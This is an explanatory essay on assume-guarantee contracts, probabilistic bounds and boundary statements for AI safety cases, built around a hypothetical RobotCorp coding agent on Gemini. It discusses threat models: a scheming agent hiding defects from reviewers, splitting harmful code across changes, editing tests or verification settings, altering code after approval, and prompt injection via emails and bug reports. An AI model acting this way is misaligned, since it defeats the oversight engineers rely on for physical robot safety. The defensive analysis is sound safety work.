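Google tests Gemini, and RobotCorp has its own reviewers. Neither company can watch the other's work, but each can write down what it promises and which conditions the promise depends on. An assume-guarantee contract is a statement of this kind. It sets out what a component guarantees, provided that its surroundings meet stated conditions. Makers of cars and aircraft needed such contracts once they began to buy whole subsystems from suppliers, because engineers found some errors only when they put the parts together. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) presents a mathematical theory of these contracts.

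### Satisfying, replacing and combining contracts

The theory deals in sets of runs, where a run is one complete history of what a component and its surroundings do. A contract is a pair

C = (A, G).

The assumption A is the set of runs in which the surroundings meet the stated conditions. The guarantee G is the set of runs in which the promised result occurs. If M is the set of runs that a component can produce, the component satisfies the contract when

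M ∩ A ⊆ G.

The guarantee G holds in every run of the component where the assumption A holds, so no run falls in A ∩ ¬G.

In each job for RobotCorp's coding agent, the assumption is that the request to Gemini states the robot's speed limit, and the guarantee is that the code Gemini returns keeps to that limit. Gemini breaks this contract only if the request states the limit and the code exceeds it. If the request leaves the limit out, Gemini can return code that runs the robot at any speed and still satisfy the contract. A supplier who assumes something impossible therefore guarantees nothing, because every component satisfies a contract whose assumption never holds.

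*Pacti* (2023) counts a component E as an environment of the contract if E satisfies the assumptions A. RobotCorp's scaffold meets this condition if it includes the speed limit in every request for motion code. RobotCorp needs to know both this about the scaffold and the corresponding fact about Gemini before it can conclude that the code keeps to the limit.

Refinement tells RobotCorp when it can replace one component with another. Contract C₂ refines C₁ if

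A₁ ⊆ A₂ and G₂ ⊆ G₁,

which means that C₂ assumes no more and guarantees no less. (By convention, each G also includes every run outside A, since the promise doesn't apply to those runs.) Suppose a new version of Gemini keeps to the limit whether the limit is in the request or in a linked file. Its contract refines the old one, so RobotCorp's argument survives the change, provided that someone has evidence for the new contract. Now suppose the new version stays 10% below the limit, but only if the limit is in the system prompt. The guarantee is stronger and the assumption is more demanding, so refinement fails, and RobotCorp would have to change its scaffold before it could use the new version.

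Two contracts combine as follows:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The joint guarantee is that both guarantees hold. The joint assumption starts as both assumptions, but the last term weakens it by also allowing every run in which at least one guarantee fails. Components that satisfy their contracts never produce those runs together, so nobody outside has to prevent them. For example, the scaffold might guarantee that it copies the speed limit into every request, assuming an engineer has entered the limit in the job form. That guarantee satisfies Gemini's assumption, so the pair's only remaining assumption is that the engineer has entered the limit. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the same formulas for any finite number of contracts.

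This weakening can lead to circular reasoning because, as *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) notes, each component is part of the other's environment. Suppose one guarantee is that the agent's defects are rare, and the other is that the reviewers catch them. The agent imitates the code already in the product, so whether its defects are rare may depend on whether the reviewers have kept that code clean. The reviewers, in turn, can cope only if defects are rare. A careless author would use each guarantee to satisfy the other's assumption and conclude that both hold unconditionally.

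The formula doesn't allow this. For the contracts (Y, X) and (X, Y), the joint assumption is X ∪ Y, so the combined contract is "if at least one of these holds, both do", which still allows both to fail. RobotCorp can break the circle by ordering the promises in time. It starts from code that people have already checked, and each week's promise relies only on the previous week's.

### When a promise holds only most of the time

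No one can promise that Gemini will never exceed a stated limit, so the contract needs probabilities. Suppose RobotCorp has shown that no harm occurs in a run where the assumption and the guarantee both hold. Every harmful run then lies either in A ∩ ¬G or outside A, and

P(harm) ≤ P(A ∩ ¬G) + P(¬A).

The chance of harm is at most the chance that the guarantee fails while the assumption holds, plus the chance that the assumption fails. This bound holds even if the two failures are not independent.

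As an invented example, count code that exceeds the speed limit as the harm. Gemini receives the limit and exceeds it in 1 job in 10,000, and the scaffold leaves the limit out in 1 job in 1,000. The bound is

0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011,

or 11 in 10,000, and ten of those eleven come from the assumption. A model ten times better would lower the bound only to 10.1 in 10,000, whereas a scaffold ten times better would lower it to 2. Over 6,000 jobs, the original figures allow an average of up to 6.6 dangerous changes, of which 6 would be due to missing limits. Google can do nothing about those 6, but RobotCorp could probably prevent most of them in an afternoon by having the scaffold refuse to send an incomplete request.

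The contract must also state the unit for each failure rate. A rate of 1 in 10,000 per job is a far weaker guarantee than the same rate over three months.

The bound counts every failed assumption as harmful, which may be too pessimistic. If Gemini chose a safe speed in nine out of ten jobs where the limit was missing, the second term would fall to 1 in 10,000 and the total to 2 in 10,000. But a supplier that tests only what it promised will never run jobs without the limit, so RobotCorp would have to test those itself.

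*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) adds a probability distribution over inputs to the contract. A buyer can then tell a supplier how the inputs will vary and ask for a component that meets its guarantee in, say, 90% of runs. If one component satisfies its contract with probability at least β₁ and another with probability at least β₂, the pair satisfies the combined contract with probability at least β₁ × β₂, so two components at 99% each give at least 98.01%.

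The theorem requires the two components to have separate random inputs, so it doesn't apply to an agent and a reviewer that read the same bug report. The distribution of inputs is also a problem for a general-purpose model, because Google can't give a success rate for RobotCorp's jobs without knowing what those jobs are like.

### Three layers for an agent

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply this kind of reasoning to agents built on language models. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot in a care home to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if a resident needs it, and leave residents alone during rest periods. The agent's plan has to pass three layers:

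- The user layer compares the plan with the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies before the robot observes anything.
- The operational layer uses the sensors to decide whether the robot may act under present conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer limits speed, force and distance while the robot moves.

The user layer guarantees what the operational layer assumes, and the operational layer guarantees what the functional layer assumes. These dependencies aren't circular because they run in only one direction.

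Bensalem and colleagues give several bounds on the chance that all three guarantees hold. The Bonferroni bound needs only each layer's own success rate:

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2.

With three layers at 99%, this is 0.97. The chain rule is exact but needs conditional rates:

P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU.

Here p_O|U is the operational layer's success rate when the user layer has succeeded, and p_F|OU is the functional layer's rate when both of the others have. If all three factors are 99%, the result is 0.9703, only slightly above the Bonferroni bound of 0.97. The difference grows when the layers are less reliable and each layer's success makes the next layer more likely to succeed. In the paper's illustration, with layers at 95%, 90% and 92%, the Bonferroni bound is 77%. With conditional rates of 94% and 96%, the chain rule gives 85.7%.

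Neither result is close to what a safety case for robots needs. To keep the chance of any failure below 1 in 10,000 by the Bonferroni bound, each layer could fail only about 1 time in 30,000. Strengthening the good layers also doesn't compensate for a bad one. If the operational layer in the illustration drops to 75%, the bound falls to 62%, and raising the other two layers to 99% increases it only to 73%.

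The title's claim that three layers are "structurally required" is based on when information becomes available. Nobody can check the state of a room before observing it, or a movement before it starts. This is a convincing reason to make the checks in that order. The claim that three layers are necessary is less impressive, because Bensalem and colleagues count a single component that makes the three checks in turn as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries, so hardly any working design could be a counterexample. RobotCorp can still use these three layers. One check would determine whether the agent may do this job at all, another would determine whether the repository holds the right robot's current limits, and a speed limiter would act while the robot runs.

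The position paper has no experiments, and it describes its bounds as a target for certification rather than certificates that anyone can use today. The main difficulty is estimating the rates, because each step of an agent's work depends on earlier ones, so the steps are not independent samples, and errors in the estimates accumulate from layer to layer. When the model changes, the wording of the contracts can stay, but someone has to measure the rates again.

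A second open problem is that, in the classical theory, a guarantee lapses completely as soon as its assumption fails. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer guarantees that weaken in proportion to the violation, but that requires a measure of how far one behaviour is from another. Engineers have such measures for speeds and times, but nobody has an adequate one for the meaning of a plan. The design also covers only a single agent. To extend it, they propose a further layer that traces every instruction from another agent back to a verified human.

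### Contracts that software enforces

*Agent Contracts* (2026) puts contracts into the software around an agent to limit the resources the agent may use. Soft enforcement shows the agent how much of its budget remains, but the agent may ignore this information. Hard enforcement halts the agent between actions. The number of tokens in a call to the model is known only when the call ends, so the agent can exceed even a hard limit by one call.

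*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks each tool call before it runs. Its contracts can refer to earlier actions, for example to require an approval before any refund. An ordinary program applies the contracts without consulting a model, so the same record always gets the same verdict. The verdict also shows whether an assumption or a guarantee was broken.

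In one test, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash handled customer requests in seven settings such as a bank and a hotel. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks it did not carry out.

| Protection | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| The rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model that judges each call | 24% | 98% |
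| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, safety under the prompted rules fell to 45%, while safety under ContrAgent stayed at 98%. This is the best evidence so far that a deployer can guarantee something about an agent without relying on the model to behave well. RobotCorp could use the same method to ensure the agent never edits the speed tests.

The guarantee covers only violations that the listed rules address. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs in which agents had done something forbidden, the contracts caught about 75%, and they attribute nearly all the misses to violations that no contract covered. They also replayed attacks hidden in material that agents read, and ContrAgent cut the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. But it took its list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which a real company would not have.

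Under a contract, breaking a trivial rule also counts as much as breaking an important one. On another benchmark, there was no task that Claude 3.7 completed in all four attempts without breaking a rule. It usually broke the rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude 3.7 completed 19% to 59% of tasks, depending on the domain, in all four attempts with no violations.

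*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires more of the agent, which must attach to each tool call a mathematical proof that the call keeps every clause of the contract. A small program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent may spend at most €2,000, send a family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. A malicious email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere. The agent tries, but no valid proof exists, so the Airlock does not run the call.

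Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold whatever the agent's intentions, and they checked the mathematics with the proof assistant Lean. The result still depends on the Airlock isolating the agent and on accurate descriptions of what each tool does. RobotCorp would need someone to describe how a line of code affects the speed of an arm, which may be most of the effort. The framework so far covers one agent under one contract. Xiao and colleagues also leave combining contracts across agents to future work, so neither system yet uses the composition formula for the purpose RobotCorp needs.

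### A contract between two safety cases

Safety-case authors make the same kind of link in prose. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, extended Goal Structuring Notation so that authors can divide a safety case into modules. Each module has an interface that lists the claims it supports, the context it depends on, and the claims it needs from other modules. A contract between two modules records which claims in one meet the needs of the other, and the author has to confirm that the two contexts agree. This check alone would have stopped RobotCorp from reusing Google DeepMind's case, since "inside Google, under Google's oversight" contradicts "at RobotCorp".

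Zheng and colleagues treat contracts for learned components as documentation of assumptions and intended properties, and warn that a contract is not a formal guarantee in itself and still needs evidence. They also want a component to report an "unknown" or degraded status when its assumptions fail, instead of passing on a result that looks normal.

The hypothetical contract below covers a named version of Gemini that writes motion code in RobotCorp's scaffold for three months. Google bases its figure on the assumption that RobotCorp's clauses hold.

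| Clause | Who owes it | How to check it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request for motion code states the robot's speed limit and its units | RobotCorp | The scaffold blocks and logs incomplete requests | Discard the code from that job |
| The agent has only the tools on an attached list | RobotCorp | Compare the settings at the start and end of each run | Google's figure lapses until someone retests |
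| Google serves the named version and gives 30 days' notice of any change | Google | Version label in each reply; a fixed set of test jobs every day | The agent stops |
| Given both of RobotCorp's clauses, the code exceeds the stated limit in at most 1 job in 10,000 | Google | Google's results on jobs that both companies agree are typical | RobotCorp suspends the agent and rechecks its code |
| Google reports any newly found way in which this version produces or hides defects within 72 hours | Google | Difficult; compare with public reports | RobotCorp rechecks the affected code |

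The contract supports one claim in RobotCorp's safety case, that the agent rarely writes code that breaks a speed limit. Google's conditions leave out RobotCorp's reviewers because the argument would be circular again if Google's figure depended on good reviewing and the reviewers relied on that figure.

It also gives the testing to the party that has the resources to do it. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires running about 30,000 jobs without a failure. That is five times as many as RobotCorp's agent does in three months, but Google could run that many and share the results with every customer who has similar jobs.

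### Promises that are hard to write or keep

A speed limit is an easy case because it is a number. A guarantee that a model "gives no meaningful help with a weapon" defines a set of runs only if somebody can decide, for each run, whether it belongs. Whether help is meaningful depends on what the person already knows, what they could have learned from a textbook, and what they got from other conversations or models. ContrAgent has the same problem on a smaller scale. On a benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour, the cases it missed depended on meaning, which a program that checks tool calls can't judge.

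A developer can substitute a checkable guarantee, such as "the classifiers block 99% of an agreed set of dangerous requests". This makes the contract precise, but the safety case then needs a separate argument that blocking those requests prevents meaningful help, and most of the doubt shifts to that argument. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that, for a clause no formula captures, the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular model with a particular prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as the truth. This settles disputes between a family and a travel agency quite well. It is less suitable for weapons, because if the expert is wrong, the harm happens even though everyone has kept the contract.

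A developer can't always enforce its assumptions about users. RobotCorp can enforce the clause about speed limits because every request passes through its scaffold, but the developer of a public chat service can't make "users will not seek weapons" true by writing it into its terms. P(¬A) can be a measured rate when the assumption fails by accident, but it is 1 for someone who breaks the assumption on purpose, which makes the bound useless. Some users of a public model will do this, so a realistic assumption would have to cover whatever any user might send. The guarantee must then hold without users' cooperation, through the developer's own safeguards, or through the weights alone if the developer publishes them.

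When every guarantee has to hold, adding the failure rates is always safe, even if the failures are correlated. For two components that are each 99% reliable, this gives 98%, just below the 98.01% that independence would give. Correlation matters much more for a backup, such as a reviewing model that may share the agent's mistakes. Bensalem and colleagues argue that positive correlation makes their bounds overly cautious. That is correct for layers that must all work, but RobotCorp shouldn't assume it applies to its reviewing model.

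### Developers do not supply their half

Google has made RobotCorp no promises like those in the table, which is typical. Barrett and colleagues found in August 2026 that frontier developers do not give customers component safety cases, which cover the model as part of someone else's system. They argue that even Google DeepMind's published inability case was really a control case, because it relied on Google's own oversight.

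An inability case that makes no assumptions about oversight would be very useful to customers, but Barrett and colleagues expect that such arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable models. A case that the model is aligned, and therefore safe in any deployment, would also be useful, though they know of none. Customers therefore have to design their own controls and prove that they work, which the RobotCorp exercise showed to be difficult even on paper.

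They recommend that developers supply three things with a model. The conditions of use would state what the customer has to do for the developer's claim to hold. Suppliers of industrial electronics, cars and railway signalling already state such conditions. A failure analysis would describe how the model fails and how often, so that customers don't have to infer this from accidents. Capability results for an identified configuration would show customers how strong an adversary to use when they test their own controls. RobotCorp could use these results instead of guessing how well a scheming agent could hide a defect.

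Developers may understandably hesitate, because a published failure rate could expose them to legal claims and nobody can write conditions of use for everything a general-purpose model might do. But Google could offer a contract that covers only coding agents in a few named scaffolds, much as a railway supplier makes a generic case for one class of stations.

Until then, RobotCorp should fill in the table itself and treat Google's clauses as assumptions to test. It can't run 30,000 jobs, but 6,000 bench jobs without a failure would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 5 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Adding the 1 job in 1,000 that lacks a speed limit raises the bound to about 15 in 10,000. If the scaffold blocks incomplete requests, the bound drops back to about 5 in 10,000.

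## Write the boundary statement, check it and keep it current

RobotCorp's table of promises covers only the connection between its agent and Google. The whole boundary belongs in a boundary statement, a page or two near the front of the safety case where a reviewer can find which system the claims are about and when they stop applying. Most of the hard choices come before the writing, but collecting them in one place exposes contradictions, such as the one in RobotCorp's published boundary.

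### What the statement contains

Buhl and colleagues call this part of a safety case its scope and want it to include:

- a detailed specification of the system and its intended deployment, including the training process, the safeguards, and whether users get the weights or only an API;
- the changes to either that the case already covers, and those that require an updated case;
- any other limits, such as a period of two years, an assumption that a safeguard resists jailbreaks, or an excluded use such as medical diagnosis.

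They add that the developer may have to explain how it will prevent excluded uses. For example, a boundary statement that excludes medical diagnosis does little to protect a patient whose doctor uses the model for diagnosis anyway.

The limits on change should be measurable where possible. Besides the year of gains from scaffolding and prompting, the developer in Buhl and colleagues' example allows for additional training that uses over 10% of the original computation. Once the model has used up these allowances, the developer must prepare a new case. The developer can easily count its own training computation, but to notice when scaffolds have improved by a year's worth, someone has to keep testing the model with the best ones available.

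Barrett and colleagues add a distinction this list lacks, between what the author argues for and what the author takes for granted. They want the description to cover what is inside the assured boundary, what is in the environment, what is out of scope, and how the system can change while the claim lasts. To assure something here means to support a claim about it with evidence in the same case.

### RobotCorp's published boundary

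Barrett and colleagues put four things inside RobotCorp's boundary:

- Gemini 2.5 together with the company's scaffold and permission set;
- the controls that monitor the generated code;
- changes to the robots that limit the harm if bad code gets through;
- monitoring for attacks by the agent on other systems, and for effects of the code on areas such as finance.

The environment contains what the case relies on but does not assure. It consists of the base Gemini 2.5 agent as supplied, the internet and wider network, RobotCorp's corporate functions, laws and regulations, and the decision-maker.

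The top-level claim covers every configuration that RobotCorp uses during the three months. If the model version, scaffold or permission set changes, the agent may still propose edits to the product code, but it may not merge them into the shared code until the new configuration passes validation.

The published argument deals only with scheming. Barrett and colleagues leave harm from human malice and from the agent's mistakes to separate safety cases, but both still count towards the top-level claim. They allow a probability of 1 in 20,000 for malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming:

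1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000.

Even a perfect argument about scheming would therefore leave three quarters of the allowance unsupported until someone writes the other two cases. A boundary statement should list such topics as "covered by another case" and name that case. Listing them as "excluded" could make a reader think that the 1 in 10,000 does not include them.

### Is Gemini inside or outside?

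Gemini appears on both sides of this boundary. Barrett and colleagues write that RobotCorp "assures the configured instance, and not the model". This is sensible, since a company can test a whole machine without vouching for how a supplier made one of its parts. But the entry leaves unclear what RobotCorp assumes about Gemini, and the argument is inconsistent on this point. One branch includes the claim that the Gemini agent cannot deliberately sabotage code, which is largely a claim about the model. The branch on code oversight assumes an adversary who codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. Barrett and colleagues expect to delete the inability branch, which would remove the worst of the conflict.

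Some reliance on Gemini would remain. RobotCorp's test results apply only while Google serves the version that RobotCorp tested. The tests of RobotCorp's reviewers also depend on how well the testers hid their planted defects, and they would be much less reassuring if Gemini could hide defects better. A consistent entry puts Gemini's weights and Google's service outside the boundary and states both assumptions:

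> The system boundary includes RobotCorp's scaffold, its permission set, the setting that selects the Gemini version, and the checks on all code the agent submits. The safety case relies on Google serving the selected version unchanged, and on Gemini being no better at hiding defects than the people or models that planted defects to test RobotCorp's reviewers, but it does not assure either. It does not rely on Gemini being aligned or unable to scheme.

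RobotCorp still tests Gemini and the scaffold together and treats the results as evidence about the agent. It makes no claim about Gemini in anyone else's scaffold.

The table completes the statement. The three-month limit, the two separate cases and the retesting of new configurations come from the published case, and most of the other details are invented.

| Entry | RobotCorp's wording |
|---|---|
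| System | The items listed as inside above, plus code review, the release process and the robots' physical limits |
| Intended deployment | Product engineers use the agent to propose code for two named robot models |
| Relied on but not assured | The two assumptions about Gemini; customers keep each robot's load within its rated weight |
| Covered by another case | Human malice; the agent's mistakes |
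| Excluded | Use of the agent by the safety and security teams |
| Changes already covered | Replacement reviewers who pass the planted-defect test; cosmetic changes to the engineers' screens |
| Changes that need retesting and an updated case | A different Gemini version, scaffold, tool or permission; a new robot model of the same kind |
| Changes that need a new case | Robots that lift patients; letting the agent update robots already in service |
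| Expiry | Three months after approval, or earlier if essential evidence expires |

The team needs a new safety case if a change introduces hazards that nobody has analysed or alters the decision the case supports. For smaller changes, the team can keep the argument and replace the evidence.

### Check the statement in this order

Fixing a failed check can move the boundary, so the team should start again from the top after each repair.

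1. *Every hazard traces to something inside the boundary or to a stated assumption.* A sign of failure is that two teams each believe the other's case covers a hazard. RobotCorp's rule assigns a scenario with several causes to the branch for its main cause, but Barrett and colleagues have not yet tested the rule on mixed scenarios. Suppose that an outsider's hidden instruction leads the agent to plant a defect, and the agent then conceals it for reasons of its own. The authors of the misuse and scheming cases could both leave this out.

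2. *The tested configuration is the deployed one.* Someone should compare the two records line by line. The check fails if a version number is missing from the test report, or if the deployed agent has a permission that the tested one lacked. The comparison should include the agent's memory.

3. *The statement lists every access route.* Product code that matches neither an agent's job nor a human author is a sign of a missing route, as was the unfiltered traffic on Anthropic's feedback platforms. RobotCorp has a weakness here. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that only a policy, with no technical restriction behind it, keeps the agent away from the safety case and its review, so forbidden use might go undetected.

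4. *Every assumption has an owner and a monitor.* The owner should be a named person who still has the job, and the monitor should alert that person when the assumption fails. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe an agent that staff in the legal department of a major aerospace company had built for themselves. When it began to handle sensitive work, someone asked how anyone would detect a failure and who would get the alert. Nobody could answer.

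5. *No exclusion removes the main path to harm.* To test this, the team puts each excluded harm back and estimates the risk again. If the top-level claim then fails, or nobody can tell whether it holds, the exclusion was doing too much of the work. Barrett and colleagues compared their case with British guidance on malicious insiders and noticed that it did not consider an agent that helps a malicious person reach RobotCorp's systems. They consider it reasonable to leave misuse to another case in a research exercise, but write that in real engineering it might mean the team had focused on the wrong risks.

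Leaving a harm to another case passes the last check only if that case exists and covers the same configuration over the same period.

### Triggers and expiry dates

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends defining in advance which events require a reassessment, how data from actual use reach the people who maintain the case, and at which model version, deployment or capability level the case stops holding. The table applies this to RobotCorp.

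| Trigger | What it puts in doubt | What RobotCorp does at once |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The lists of hazards and access routes | Keeps the tool switched off |
| Wider permissions | The limits on what the agent can reach | Keeps the old permissions |
| New Gemini version | Every test result for the agent | Lets the agent propose changes but not merge them |
| Better public scaffold | The assumption about how well Gemini hides defects | Lets the agent continue, and plants new defects written with that scaffold |
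| Heavier load on a robot | The robot's speed limit | Lowers the limit or stops the robot |
| Incident or near miss | Whichever claim should have prevented it | Suspends the affected work |

A better public scaffold does not change RobotCorp's agent, because RobotCorp has fixed its own scaffold. It matters much more to a developer who makes an inability claim about published weights.

The heavier load is easy to overlook because nothing about the AI changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a claim about a deployed robot can stop being true without an obvious failure, and lists changes to the robot's load, sensors, workspace, users and network among the possible causes. With the same braking force, doubling the moving mass doubles the stopping distance from a given speed. A customer who fits a heavier gripper could therefore make a previously safe speed limit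 unsafe. For minor changes, the paper recommends targeted tests rather than a complete reassessment. It recommends a renewed evaluation when a change affects, for example, the robot's physical authority or people's exposure to the hazard.

Some changes to the agent won't trigger a review. Barrett and colleagues worry that the agent may become more capable as it accumulates context and learns about the code and its reviewers, even while its version, scaffold and permissions stay the same. RobotCorp can deal with this only by repeating tests on a schedule with the agent's current memory, or by regularly clearing that memory.

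An expiry date makes somebody do this. The date should depend on how long the evidence stays valid. Suppose that RobotCorp treats a planted-defect test as valid for 90 days, runs it on 1 September, and approves a three-month safety case on 1 October. The test result expires on 30 November, so the case's claim about reviewers would have no support throughout December. RobotCorp has to repeat the test by 30 November or let the case expire that day.

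Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, in which each item of evidence carries the exact configuration it describes, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. A change then invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed part. For example, a new motor supplier might invalidate a bench test of speeds but not a trial of whether reviewers notice deleted tests. The method works only if these lists are complete, and Srivastava has not validated it empirically.

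The team must also decide what happens if the date passes and nobody has renewed the case. By default, RobotCorp's agent should then lose its right to merge automatically. If a manager has to remember to withdraw that right, they could forget during a busy month and extend the safety case without meaning to.

### Dynamic safety cases

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed semi-automated software that systematically revises a safety case as the AI system changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes their "dynamic safety cases", which link claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. They demonstrated the software on a case about cyber capabilities.

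At RobotCorp, an indicator might be the share of planted defects that reviewers catch. Suppose the safety team plants 20 defects a week and sounds an alarm when reviewers miss two or more. If reviewers really catch 99% of defects, a false alarm occurs in about 1.7% of weeks, or roughly once in five three-month periods. If they slip to 95%, the alarm goes off in about 26% of weeks:

1 − 0.95^20 − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19 ≈ 0.26.

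The chance of noticing within four weeks is then about 71%. That is far better than waiting for the next annual audit, but reviewers could easily spend a month missing five times as many defects as the case allows before anyone notices. A lower alarm threshold would detect the problem sooner but cause more false alarms. No indicator can reveal a hazard that is missing from the case.

For updates, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a reusable argument that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The argument requires evidence that the update went through formal change control, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one, and that the indicators stay within limits set beforehand. If an update doubles an agent's failure rate on hard jobs from 5% to 10%, a test with 100 jobs per version will find no statistically significant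 difference about three times in four. RobotCorp should therefore use an equivalence margin instead of relying on the absence of a significant difference. It should also compare each version with the one it originally approved, because small losses compound. Ten updates that each raise the defect rate by 10% multiply it by about 2.6, even though each version looks acceptable compared with the one before it.

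Levy and Berger later tested a related idea in a small trial. They built an AI auditor that checks whether an agent's sources, tools, output format and owner are still in order. In six scenarios, the auditor reached the decisions they expected and reported "unknown" when it lacked evidence. But Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, and did not measure how many real failures the auditor would miss. They also point out that an AI auditor, like the agents it checks, can change without anyone noticing.

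*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) goes further and connects what an agent may do to the state of the evidence. In one experiment, the system reduced a share-trading agent's authority after its model was replaced, because the old evidence no longer supported the same claim. In another, the model, prompt, tools and credentials stayed the same, but the system also reduced the agent's authority when the market moved into conditions that the evaluation had not covered. The second result is more useful for RobotCorp because a list of software versions would not have revealed the problem.

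### Give the agent the right to merge

Suppose RobotCorp's agent has so far only proposed changes, and the head of product development now wants it to merge them too. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) argues that an agent's power to propose, edit, merge or release should depend on the current state of assurance and the consequences of a mistake. RobotCorp can apply this by checking the request against each entry in its boundary statement in turn.

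The system entry changes because the new permission creates a new configuration. The team has to repeat the planted-defect tests with the permission switched on, in a copy of the product code that no robot uses.

Code review was already inside the boundary, but an agent that can merge might now get approval for a harmless change, edit it and then merge the edited version. The release process must therefore tie each approval to the exact text the reviewers read, and cancel the approval after any later edit.

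The published case also assumes that the adversary cannot write to the verification environment or to the record that links each change to an approved requirement. If RobotCorp keeps the settings for its automatic tests alongside the product code, the agent's right to merge could make this assumption false. RobotCorp should move those settings somewhere the agent cannot write and confirm that the agent's attempts to change them fail.

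The people who wrote the other two cases also have to agree, since they may have assumed that a person merges every change. An outsider who hid an instruction in a bug report could previously get the agent to propose bad code, but might now get it merged. If the misuse case can no longer support its figure of 1 in 20,000, the top-level claim fails even though the scheming argument still holds.

The excluded uses stay the same, but RobotCorp needs to check the access routes again. The agent's new credential should work only from the approved scaffold. If it also works from an engineer's laptop or an unapproved sub-agent, it opens a route to the product code that RobotCorp's tests did not cover.

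The published case includes an analysis of the agent's whole history of changes, to find harmful code that the agent has split across several of them. Another condition is that this analysis finishes before the changes are released. If the agent makes 6,000 changes in 90 days and the analysis takes three days, about 200 changes in the product code will be awaiting results at any time. If RobotCorp also releases software once a week, a change merged at a random time has a 3 in 7 chance (about 43%) of being released before its analysis finishes. RobotCorp can avoid this by holding every merged change for at least three days before release.

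On the published evidence, the answer to the head of product development has to be no, because RobotCorp has not yet gathered any of the evidence for its code-oversight controls. It could pay for the missing tests and meanwhile let the agent merge into a separate copy of the code that never reaches a robot. If the tests succeed, the approval should name the configuration and the files the agent may change, and the right to merge should end when the safety case expires or a trigger requires retesting.
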